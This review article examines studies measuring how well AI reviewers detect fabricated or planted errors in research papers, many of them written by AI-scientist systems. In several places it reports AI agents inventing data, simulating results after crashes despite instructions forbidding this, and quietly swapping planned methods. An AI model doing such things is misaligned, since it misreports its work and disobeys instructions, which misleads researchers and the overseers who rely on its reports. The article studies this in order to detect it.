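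A machine wrote every invented paper in the test, while people presumably wrote most of the ICLR submissions. A model could therefore tell the two groups apart by their prose without considering whether any experiment took place. The instructions may have encouraged this. *BadScientist*'s project page describes the task as detecting AI-generated content. In the paper, Jiang and colleagues describe it as finding unsupported claims and invented evidence, and say they don't mean it to catch AI-assisted writing. It isn't clear which wording the models received.

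Newer models could make this problem worse. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can identify the author of a text, found that leading models rarely mistake fully human writing for AI writing. Such a model might score almost perfectly on the mixed set only by recognizing machine prose. That skill would be useless if an AI-scientist system had written all the papers, because the model would also flag those with real experiments. A better test would compare invented papers with machine-written papers whose experiments were actually run.

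The invented papers also differ from what AI-scientist systems usually produce. Jiang and colleagues' program was built to deceive and had no real results. An AI-scientist system is more likely to invent one ablation study in a paper whose main experiment ran, or to report a baseline's score as the new method's. These faults could be easier to spot because the system isn't built to hide them, or harder because most of the surrounding numbers are real, and the study can't show which.

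A false-alarm rate of 45% seems very high, but no human referees judged the same 100 papers either, so nobody knows how many a careful person would have flagged. The true rate might also be slightly lower, because the team treated all 50 ICLR submissions as genuine and one or two of them could contain fabricated results.

The study won a best-paper award at Agents4Science, the conference whose submissions Chen and colleagues audited. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by an AI coding agent, found working code for generating and reviewing the papers. But it found no raw reviews and no scripts for calculating the detection rates, so readers couldn't recompute the percentages from the submitted code. The submission pointed to an external repository for the results. The table of detection results is at least internally consistent, since the detection and false-alarm rates imply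 the reported numbers of correct labels.

The auditing agent listed as a critical problem that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did not exist, although OpenAI had released all four. The agent's knowledge was probably out of date, and an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript could easily make the same mistake about a genuine paper that uses a recent model or dataset.

### Evidence from newer models

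OpenAI has since replaced all three reviewer models, but as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones.

Results for newer reviewers on other tests don't fill the gap. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested nine AI reviewers on unaltered astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and a panel judged which of their criticisms were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were false for six of the nine reviewers. These rates aren't comparable with o3's 45%, because they are shares of criticisms, not of papers. For example, one GPT-5.5 reviewer made 131 criticisms of 15 papers, and 12 of them (9%) were false, but those 12 could have affected as many as 12 of the 15 papers.

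*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) provides more direct evidence about newer models as writers. It presents a program that looks for invented results using only a paper's tables. Huang, Peng and Qu collected 1,012 recent papers written by people on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics with made-up results.

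The detector relies on the idea that a language model can copy the layout of a results table more easily than the uneven numbers that real measurements produce. GPT-2, a small, older language model, is used to calculate the perplexity, or unexpectedness, of three versions of each table: the full table, the table with its numbers hidden, and the digits alone. Digits with unusually high perplexity compared with the headings count as a sign of invention. The program also checks for patterns that were more common in the invented tables, such as repeated values and neatly ordered columns. A classifier trained on the GPT-4o papers combines these signs, with a threshold meant to flag about 5% of human papers.

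This detector caught 93% of GPT-4o's invented papers in the test set, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. When Huang and colleagues tried it on 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2, it caught only 22% at the same false-alarm rate. In a pool of 1,000 papers with 100 invented ones, about 66% of its flags would be correct if GPT-4o had written the invented papers, and about 31% if GPT-5.2 had. Both figures are higher than o3's 17%, but the detector would miss 78 of the 100 invented papers if GPT-5.2 had written them.

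GPT-5.2 may leave fewer traces than GPT-4o, or the detector may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o. Retraining it on GPT-5.2 papers would help separate these explanations. Some traces remain, since the detector still gives a GPT-5.2 paper a higher suspicion score than a human paper about 88% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o. But most GPT-5.2 papers score below a threshold strict enough to protect human authors from false accusations. This study compares machine-written invented papers with human-written genuine ones, so it can't show how often the detector would flag a machine-written paper with real results.

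Huang and colleagues also asked three computer science PhD candidates to judge 25 invented tables and 25 real ones without seeing the rest of the papers. They scored 66% on the same measure, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This score isn't directly comparable with o3's 77%, because o3 could read the whole paper.

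## What AI reviewers missed in real submissions written by AI

The program behind *BadScientist* was designed to invent results. Ordinary AI-scientist systems are not, and their fabricated results often start with an experiment that won't run. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a coding agent build a system that combined two published methods for planning inside a learned simulation of an environment. Training hit the platform's limits after 1% of the steps, so the agent rewrote the script around a simpler, better-known method. All three failed projects drifted from the plan in a similar way. Without supervision, a system could have gone on to write a paper about the original method.

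Their fourth project became a paper at Agents4Science 2025. The conference published its submissions and reviews, so researchers can compare the AI reviewers' comments with the code behind the papers.

### How Agents4Science reviewed its papers

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organized Agents4Science, a conference for AI-led papers that people could co-author, and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025; published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026). They rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete and gave the other 253 to three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each reviewer scored every paper from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines.

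Only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 from the AI reviewers went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers then weighed both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

The AI reviewers almost certainly didn't see any code. Bianchi and colleagues never mention giving them any, and they tuned the reviewers' instructions on anonymized ICLR papers, aiming for scores that correlated with human ones. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists an audit of each paper's code separately from the review scores. There was also no rebuttal stage, according to Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* page, so a reviewer who doubted a result couldn't ask the authors for the logs.

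The three reviewers differed widely in strictness. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. A paper that GPT-5 and Claude each scored 3 would still reach the human experts if Gemini gave it 6. On the 79 papers that the experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that some of its experiments were unfinished or that only the good results had been kept.

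The AI reviewers did catch contradictions. One noticed that a paper's text gave an R² (a measure of how well a model fits the data) of 0.0148 while its table gave 0.005. Another submission made conflicting claims about which biomarker best predicted patients' outcomes, and all three reviewers found mismatches between its abstract and its contents.

The reviews of Trehan and Chopra's paper are perhaps more typical. The AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4, and the human expert gave it 4. The reviews' main criticisms were its narrow scope and weak comparisons, though one AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses. None of the criticisms Trehan and Chopra list is about whether the experiments took place. The separate code audit found no problem in this case.

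### How FABSCORE checks a claim

Chen and colleagues used FABSCORE to run a four-stage audit of 54 of these submissions, including all 27 accepted papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

1. **Extraction.** A coding agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, and every figure. It skips settings such as the number of training rounds, and it counts a number only once if the text repeats a table. Each entry on the list is one claim.
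2. **Reading.** The agent compares each claim with the code, data and stored logs. It can settle some claims immediately, for example if the evaluation script contains a typed-in accuracy.
3. **Execution.** For each remaining claim, the agent runs the smallest command that could settle it. If a results file is missing but the project contains a script that could regenerate it, the agent must try the script first.
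4. **Verdict.** The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper, such as synthetic records in place of real ones |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does something other than the experiment in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The code matches the description, but the reported number doesn't match its output |
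| No code files | The project contains nothing relevant to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | The project contains something relevant, but not enough to decide |

If a claim has several faults, the agent records only the one that occurs earliest in the experiment, so data fabrication takes priority over the other two types. A misattributed number counts as result fabrication. Missing code never counts as fabrication, because the agent needs a visible contradiction between the paper and the files. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the plot or generate the plot again, because an image file isn't enough.

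Chen and colleagues used the Claude version of FABSCORE for the full audit. Its precision was 98.6% in the human check of 30 papers, but only ten of those papers came from Agents4Science. Its recall is unknown, and its counts are probably too low, since the GPT-5.4 version found many more confirmed fabrications.

The results of other audits also depend on which model does the checking. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 submissions to *Into the Unknown* with a second AI judge, twice as many passed as under the benchmark's official judge.

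The term "fabrication" is also broad here. Across all 144 papers that Chen and colleagues audited, 45% of the experiment fabrications used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of an experiment, 24% came from wrong formulas, and a few came from ordinary bugs. About 40% of all the fabricated claims rested on simulated values or mock data, which most people would call made up. The rest include many errors in work that was actually done.

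### Fabrication by source

| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabricated claims | Unverifiable claims | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
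| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

About half of the claims made by MLR-Agent, the research system that comes with *MLR-Bench*, were fabricated, and all of the fabricated claims were in half of its papers. Unless those papers were much longer than the others, nearly every number in them was fabricated. In the accepted conference papers, by contrast, only a small share of claims were fabricated, but they were spread over most of the papers.

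FARS, the newest system, had a far lower rate of fabrication than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because it used stronger models and divided the work among its agents more elaborately. The sources also differed in how hard their tasks were. The AI Scientist started from human-written code and fixed datasets, which probably kept its rate down. But FARS's result suggests that a high rate of fabrication isn't inevitable in machine-written papers.

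### What the AI reviewers questioned

FABSCORE found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the 54 conference papers. Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the AI reviews of those papers and asked which of these claims the reviewers had questioned. Claude counted a claim as questioned only if the review both mentioned and criticized it.

| Type of fabrication | Found by FABSCORE | Questioned by an AI reviewer | Share |
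|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

A reviewer that sees only the paper would probably do worst on experiment fabrication, because simulated numbers can be perfectly consistent. Result fabrication more often leaves a trace, because the writing model may copy a number wrongly in one place and correctly in another. A reviewer may also recognize that a dataset doesn't exist. But the 27 data claims could come from only a few papers, so the 51.9% figure is uncertain.

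The split between experiment and result fabrication is also uncertain. In the human check, experts disagreed with 25 of FABSCORE's 144 verdicts. In 18 of those cases, FABSCORE had labelled an experiment fabrication as a result fabrication.

In all, 49 reviews questioned at least one fabricated claim. Chen and colleagues again used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort these reviews by the kind of problem they raised. Thirty-one (63.3%) pointed to contradictions within the paper, and 16 pointed to implausible mathematics or missing quantitative evidence. Only two (4.1%) pointed to a mismatch between the paper and code, and those reviewers may have been reading code printed in the manuscript.

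### Counting papers instead of claims

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications that FABSCORE detected. That figure is correct as a share of claims, but one faulty script can produce a whole table of fabricated claims, and a few papers with such tables can dominate the total. The 38 papers averaged 27 fabricated claims each.

In an invented example, a script simulates all 90 results in one paper, and no reviewer notices. Two other papers contain five miscopied numbers each, and the reviewers question four in each paper. They have questioned only 8% of the fabricated claims but found something wrong in two of the three papers.

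Each of the 38 papers had three AI reviews, and 49 of the 114 reviews (43%) questioned a fabricated claim. Based on the published totals, those 49 reviews must cover at least 17 papers, since each paper had only three, and could cover all 38. The AI reviewers therefore questioned at least one fabricated claim in between 45% and 100% of the affected papers.

If each of a paper's three reviews had an independent 43% chance of questioning something, about 81% of papers would have at least one review that did. The true figure is probably lower, because an obvious contradiction is likely to catch the attention of several reviewers. Chen and colleagues don't report how the 49 reviews were spread over the papers, which a more exact figure would require. But even the minimum of 45% is more than three times the rate for claims.

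This is more favorable to AI reviewers than the headline, but a reviewer can question a number without recognizing that it is fabricated. For example, a reviewer who points out two different values of R² may assume that one is a typo, and FABSCORE's comparison still counts the claim as questioned. The comparison can also be too strict, because a reviewer who writes that all the experiments look simulated, without mentioning a particular result, may get no credit.

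A language model made these judgements, and the human experts checked only FABSCORE's flags. A low error rate in the model's judgements would not change the overall result much. If reviewers had actually questioned one in twenty of the 885 claims the model classed as unquestioned, the share of claims questioned would be 18% instead of 13.8%.

A bigger gap is that Chen and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the AI reviewers questioned the roughly 900 claims in the 54 papers that FABSCORE had verified. If the reviewers questioned 14% of those too, their criticism was unrelated to fabrication, but if they questioned 2%, it was a useful warning sign. The reviews are public, so anyone could run the same comparison on the verified claims.

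The 13.8% also leaves out any fabrication that a reviewer might have spotted in the text where FABSCORE couldn't reach a verdict.

### Accepted and rejected papers

FABSCORE found fabricated claims in 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%) and 22 of the 27 rejected ones (81.5%). The difference could mean that the reviewers noticed something, but the evidence is weak.

The samples are small, and if acceptance were unrelated to fabrication, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven.

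The difference looks larger when measured by the share of claims that were fabricated, which was 11.7% in accepted papers and 53.6% in rejected ones. But FABSCORE could not verify or refute 68.5% of the claims in accepted papers, compared with 16.5% in rejected papers. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, which lowers the ratio of rejected to accepted from 4.6 to 1.7.

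Unverifiable claims also distort the count of papers, because the program has fewer chances to find a fabrication in a paper with few checkable claims. The 59.3% for accepted papers is therefore probably a bigger underestimate than the 81.5% for rejected ones. Another 21 accepted papers had no available code, so Chen and colleagues couldn't audit them.

Accepted papers also reported more results, with about 90 claims each compared with 51 for rejected papers. The extra results may have impressed reviewers, who couldn't tell from the manuscript that the files didn't support two-thirds of them.

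Even a real difference would not show that anyone had detected fabrication. Careless work may produce both fabricated numbers and the muddled arguments that reviewers mark down. People also contributed more to the accepted papers. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of all submissions but only 14.9% of accepted ones, and the human co-authors may have removed some fabrications before submission. Finally, human experts and the organizers helped decide which papers to accept, so any difference can't be attributed to the AI reviewers alone. A better test would compare the AI reviewers' scores for papers with and without fabricated claims.

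At least 16 papers with fabricated claims got through both the AI reviewers and the people who made the final decisions. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, 2025) that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She may have seen only sound papers, but a paper with randomly generated results could give the same impression.

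A later test also found that AI reviewers passed papers with doubtful claims. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that carry out machine-learning research, had experts review the ten manuscripts that passed an initial automated review. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that 59% of the expert reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. This figure is not a fabrication rate, because an unsupported claim may just be exaggerated. *MLReplicate* concludes that automated review is useful for coarse filtering but can't replace human judgement about whether results are valid.

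### AI judges that had the code

The AI judges in *MLR-Bench* received the code along with the papers. The benchmark's research system, MLR-Agent, used one language model to think of ideas and write papers, while Claude Code, a coding agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the experiments. The tasks came from machine-learning workshops. In eight of the ten tasks chosen for experiments, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

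The benchmark's widely cited 80% comes from only ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. FABSCORE later found fabricated claims in 15 of 30 papers from the same system, some of which used other coding agents.

According to the execution logs, the agent often simulated results when a program crashed or needed unavailable software, even when its instructions explicitly forbade this.

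Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the finished papers, and the benchmark averaged their scores. The scoring guide for soundness includes explicit questions about whether the results are "real or fake" and whether they are consistent with the code. The form that The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer filled in had no such questions. Ten human experts used the same guide as the two models but mostly relied on the papers themselves.

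The AI judges gave an average soundness score of 3.73 out of 10, compared with 4.42 from the humans. The AI judges identified more invented results because they could inspect the code and logs, while the humans had to look for implausible numbers. One human noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 on a test where it should have scored about 0.5. In another paper, a human doubted the results because the R² values were unrealistic, and the AI judge found the problem in the code.

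The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code, since the AI judges may also have been stricter in general. To separate the two, someone would have to give the same judge the same papers with and without their code.

Access to the code did not make the two AI judges agree. Three different models had written papers on each of the ten tasks. The judges' average soundness scores were:

| Model that wrote the papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge |
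|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 5.3 |

Under the scoring guide, a soundness score of 1 or 2 means that none of the experimental results are reliable, while a score of 5 or 6 means that some are unreliable. The two judges therefore reached very different conclusions about the same papers and code.

Claude was stricter than Gemini on ten papers from The AI Scientist-v2, giving them an average soundness score of 2.4, compared with Gemini's 5.0. A separate check, in which AI judges flagged possible problems and people verified them, found faked results in almost all of that system's papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had run the experiments in the papers that Claude scored generously, but the samples are too small to show whether that was the reason.

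These disagreements also weaken the evidence that the benchmark's AI judges score papers much as humans do. For the papers written by o4-mini, Gemini's 2.0 and Claude's 5.6 average to 3.8, a moderate score that neither judge gave.

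## Finding errors planted in genuine papers

Nobody knows how many fabricated results the Agents4Science papers contain, so nobody can say exactly what share the AI reviewers found. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting an error into a paper they assume to be sound and seeing which reviewers find it. Researchers have tested human referees in the same way. In one trial cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 522 referees found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors.

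### How a planted-error test works

Suppose the paper about the image classifier is genuine and gives a mean accuracy of 84.2% in both its abstract and its results table. An experimenter changes the figure in the abstract to 82.4%, gives the paper to an AI reviewer and checks whether the review mentions the mismatch. Repeating this with many errors gives a detection rate. The experimenter should also give the reviewer the unaltered paper, to count false alarms.

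Models may remember well-known papers, which would distort the test. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI reviews change between model versions, reports that recent Claude models can recall papers and their first authors from titles alone. One version accepted every paper it said it recognized. Careful experimenters therefore choose papers released after the model's training cutoff.

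The most detailed test is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and planted four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one in the general content, such as a contradiction between sections. Across the three altered copies, each kind of error appeared once at each of three levels, which the team called subtle, clear and blatant. Every paper therefore had 12 errors, except one astrophysics paper that had too few equations to alter, which brought the total to 357.

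The numerical errors illustrate the difference between subtle, clear and blatant errors. In a subtle one, the upper end of a range in the abstract was changed from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body still gave 0.34. In a clear one, a 200-fold speedup was said to cut 13 hours of computing to 6 minutes, when the correct figure is about 4 minutes. In a blatant one, a whole was divided into parts of 40% and 75%.

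Language models wrote the errors. A program accepted an edit only if the text it replaced occurred exactly once in the paper and the altered paper still compiled. Three models from different companies then voted on whether each review had found each error.

### Early results

In 2023, GPT-4 found planted errors in 7 of 13 short papers, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. Full-length papers proved harder. SPOT, which Son and colleagues released in 2025, contains 91 real errors, not planted ones, from 83 published papers. Each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best but found only 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Some of its other reports may have been right, because nobody knows how many more errors those papers contain.

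Dycke and Gurevych first posted their test of faulty reasoning in the same year, and the automatic reviewers failed it. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 papers with one planted error each, models had to point to the faulty passage. GPT-5 did best but found only 39.1% of the errors, even when it could name ten passages per paper.

### Five tests from 2026

Four other tests from the second half of 2026 cover different fields and kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in an earlier set were too basic to be a useful test because the models found them too easily. Litvak made the second set harder, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

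In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) took 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and planted one methodological or statistical flaw suited to the field in each. Four current models then reviewed each article.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, worked with 257 papers from AI conferences. At first they had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of those sentences were central claims and others were trivial details. They then had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and planted contradictions at increasing distances from the main claim. This gave 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction.

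Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. The reviewers were two open-weight models that can process images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Detection rate | Measured on unaltered papers |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 preprints | 357 | 1–71% in astrophysics, 2–81% in machine learning | Share of criticisms that were clearly false |
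| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 100 | 30–71% | Nothing |
| Hamroun | 200 journal articles | 200 | 17.0–60.5% | How often models asked for major revision or rejection |
| Teo and colleagues | 257 conference papers | 1,164 | Over 70% for the best system on main claims | Whether the judge credited finds that couldn't be real |
| Alharbi | 55 conference submissions | 145 | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to cross-check | Overall scores |

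Litvak also cites a June 2026 test by Nguyen and colleagues across eight subject areas, in which the best setup found 71.6% of the planted errors. Biswas and colleagues built their own planted-error test for the AAAI conference's review system and report that the system found significantly more faults than a plain language model.

### Model and prompt

The choice of model made the largest difference in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. They first gave three models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. They then tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error, and one of nearly 6,000 words that also explained how to look for them. Claude Code, which could run programs and download papers, received the same prompts. The shares of errors found in the machine-learning papers were:

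| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement came from naming the kinds of error to look for. The team had planted exactly those kinds, so the rates for the longer prompts somewhat overstate how well the reviewers would do on real papers. An editor can ask for the same checks, but real papers also contain errors that nobody thought to list.

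A prompt can also raise the detection rate simply by making a model criticize more, as seems to have happened when Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only to detect fabrication. GPT-5.5's detection rate, however, was 17 percentage points higher with the longest prompt than with the shortest, even though its criticisms of the clean machine-learning papers fell from 131 to 69 and the clearly false ones from 12 to 9. In astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the three models' criticisms were false with the middle prompt, compared with 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt.

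Access to tools helped only when the reviewer used them. With the longest prompt, Claude Code wrote 21 Python scripts while reviewing the astrophysics papers, and it found more numerical and mathematical errors there than the same model did without tools. It wrote none with the one-sentence prompt. It never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, always runs such checks. To check numbers, two models from different companies each list the statements worth checking and quote the passages that contain them. A program keeps the statements that both models agree on, a third model rereads each passage to confirm the number, and Python does the arithmetic. Another module downloads cited papers and checks the manuscript's claims about them.

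Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer exceeded 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had memorized enough of that literature to recognize many wrong citations. The numerical and citation modules missed errors mainly because they never selected the affected statements for checking.

### Which errors reviewers find

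Blatant errors are generally easier to find than subtle ones. On average, the nine reviewers with meaningful detection rates found 57% of the subtle numerical errors in the machine-learning papers and 71% of the blatant ones. For citations, the figures were 22% and 52%.

Errors near the centre of a paper's argument are also easier to find. Teo and colleagues' own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the errors that contradicted a main claim, but its detection rate fell with distance from the main claims. It found about four times as many main-claim contradictions as the best of three older systems, one of which was The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer. Switching another of the older systems from GPT to Claude improved it considerably, so part of the gap came from the underlying model.

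How serious an error is doesn't always predict how hard it is to find. In the machine-learning papers, Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers found 71% of the typos and other cosmetic faults but only 45% of a more serious group of errors, which included references to evidence missing from the paper. A reviewer can spot a typo by reading one sentence but has to search the whole paper to establish that evidence is missing.

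Deleted text is even harder to detect. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported all its measures. No system flagged the possibility of unreported measures, although a careful referee might have.

The two models in Alharbi's test caught some kinds of error far more often than others. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a difference significant when its *p*-value was 0.08, while Qwen found at most 28%. Neither model found any of the sentences that reversed a trend, such as one saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

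Both models were worse at finding errors and gave higher scores when they had the figures. Nine errors were contradicted only by a figure, and neither model reliably checked any of these against the image. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so stronger ones may well read figures better.

### Scoring the reviews

Experimenters also usually rely on a language model to decide whether a review has found an error, and its mistakes change the measured detection rate. Teo and colleagues used o3, which almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with finding an error. But in a separate check, it recognized only 86.8% of the cases where a review had found one. If it recognized the same share throughout the test, a measured detection rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%.

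The judges in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* may slightly overcount the errors that reviewers found. One team member annotated the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the judges' votes and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges counted an error as found and the annotator did not, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the judges' count and 31.1% by the annotator's.

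In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged the reviews, and it also had the higher detection rate. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92.1%. But that doesn't rule out that Pixtral-Large detects errors more easily when it proposed them.

The studies also differ in what counts as finding an error. Teo and colleagues had their system write four reviews of each paper and counted a contradiction as found if any of the four identified it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tests an AI reviewer that keeps a log as it investigates a paper. This study is stricter and counts an error as found only if the final review lists it among the weaknesses. In some of the failures, the reviewer had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

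### False alarms

A high detection rate may partly reflect how much a reviewer writes. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's 100 errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Without extended reasoning, it made 704 comments and found 66 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 with only 227 comments. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so editors can't tell from these figures which reviewer would waste less of their time.

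Even for the unaltered articles, Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, and a recommendation that is the same for every article can't help anyone tell sound articles from flawed ones.

Still, Hamroun's figure isn't a false-alarm rate for errors. An article can pass review at a leading journal and still be unsound, and a referee can reasonably ask for major changes to a paper without mistakes. The detection rates of 17.0% to 60.5% are more specific because they measure whether the review identified the planted flaw.

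Zubeldia and colleagues counted false criticisms directly. Of GPT-5.5's 69 criticisms of the 15 clean machine-learning papers under the longest prompt, 60 were judged genuine or at least debatable, an average of four per paper, so the "clean" papers evidently had some problems. These counts probably contain some errors, because the judges agreed much less about general criticisms of clean papers than about planted errors. Criticisms of mathematics were the least reliable, and judges or software found 67% of them false in the machine-learning papers.

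### Progress since 2025

The best detection rates have risen from o3's 21.1% on SPOT to GPT-5.5's 81.1% in the machine-learning papers, but the two tests aren't equally hard. Authors and referees missed the errors in SPOT, while a model wrote the newer errors to fit a list of recognizable faults. Planted errors can also sound out of place. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of Teo and colleagues' contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

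Newer systems have improved less on older or more natural errors. *ProReviewer* reuses 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, each with a faulty finding, result or conclusion. Its own reviewer, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors. The AI Scientist-v2's reviewer, running on the much larger Qwen3.5, found 21%. The remaining problems included inconsistent numbers and confused cause and effect.

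Teo and colleagues also tried their system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. The system found 26% of these errors, or 16% if the review had to match the authors' explanation exactly. The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer found 14% and 9% on the same two measures. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning, which probably lowered the rates. None of these results comes from a model as strong as GPT-5.5, so the best reviewers of 2026 may do considerably better.

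Comparing models on the same errors gives a fairer picture of progress. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.4 found 56 or 60 of the 100 errors, depending on the reasoning setting, and GPT-5.5 found 66 or 71. But Claude Opus 4.6 found 59, and the later Opus 4.8 found only 52. In a sample this small, differences of a few errors may be due to chance.

### Planted errors and fabricated results

A planted error usually conflicts with the rest of the paper because the experimenter changes only one passage. Alharbi kept the evidence that contradicted each error because it would be unfair to expect a reviewer to find an error that nothing in the paper reveals. *SciReview*, a benchmark in which experts plant conceptual errors, excludes unsupported falsehoods. These rules make the tests fairer but leave out many fabricated results.

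An AI-scientist system that simulates an experiment can write the abstract, tables and discussion from the same invented numbers. To imitate this, an experimenter would have to raise the classifier's accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2% throughout the paper and change the results of the five separate runs and every comparison to match. A reviewer that sees only the paper would then have no reason to suspect the altered version unless 88.2% looked less plausible than 84.2%. None of the five teams describes planting such an error.

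Some kinds of planted error are closer to fabrication than others:

| Planted error | Similar fault in a machine-written paper | Does the detection rate carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract and table give different numbers | The writing model copies a result wrongly in one place | Mostly |
| Percentages or averages are impossible | The system invents statistics carelessly | Mostly |
| The methods and results sections disagree | The code does something other than the described experiment | Only if the paper reveals what the code did |
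| The text refers to evidence that isn't in the paper | The system mentions a check it never ran | Only if it doesn't also invent the evidence |
| A necessary detail is missing | The paper omits where its data came from | Poorly, because honest papers have gaps too |
| An equation or citation is wrong | None directly | No |
| None | Simulated results agree throughout the paper | Untested |
| None | The paper consistently credits a baseline's score to the new method | Untested |

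Of the planted errors, references to missing evidence most closely resemble an invented experiment. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues' program added a claim that shorter baselines (distances between antennas) had shown "visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks". The paper reports no such checks. Skepthical's instructions require it to match every mention of a figure, table or result to something in the paper, which should expose a claim like this. But a writing agent can pass this matching test by inventing a table. The team gives no separate detection rate for these errors, which probably number only about ten of the 357.

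Citation errors and fabricated experiments are different problems, but both are hard to detect because the contradictory evidence is often in another document. A manuscript can misreport a cited paper or a training log without contradicting itself. In astrophysics, Skepthical had the advantage over Claude Code because it had to open the cited papers, while Claude Code could have opened them but didn't. A reviewer with access to a project's logs could also fail to open them.

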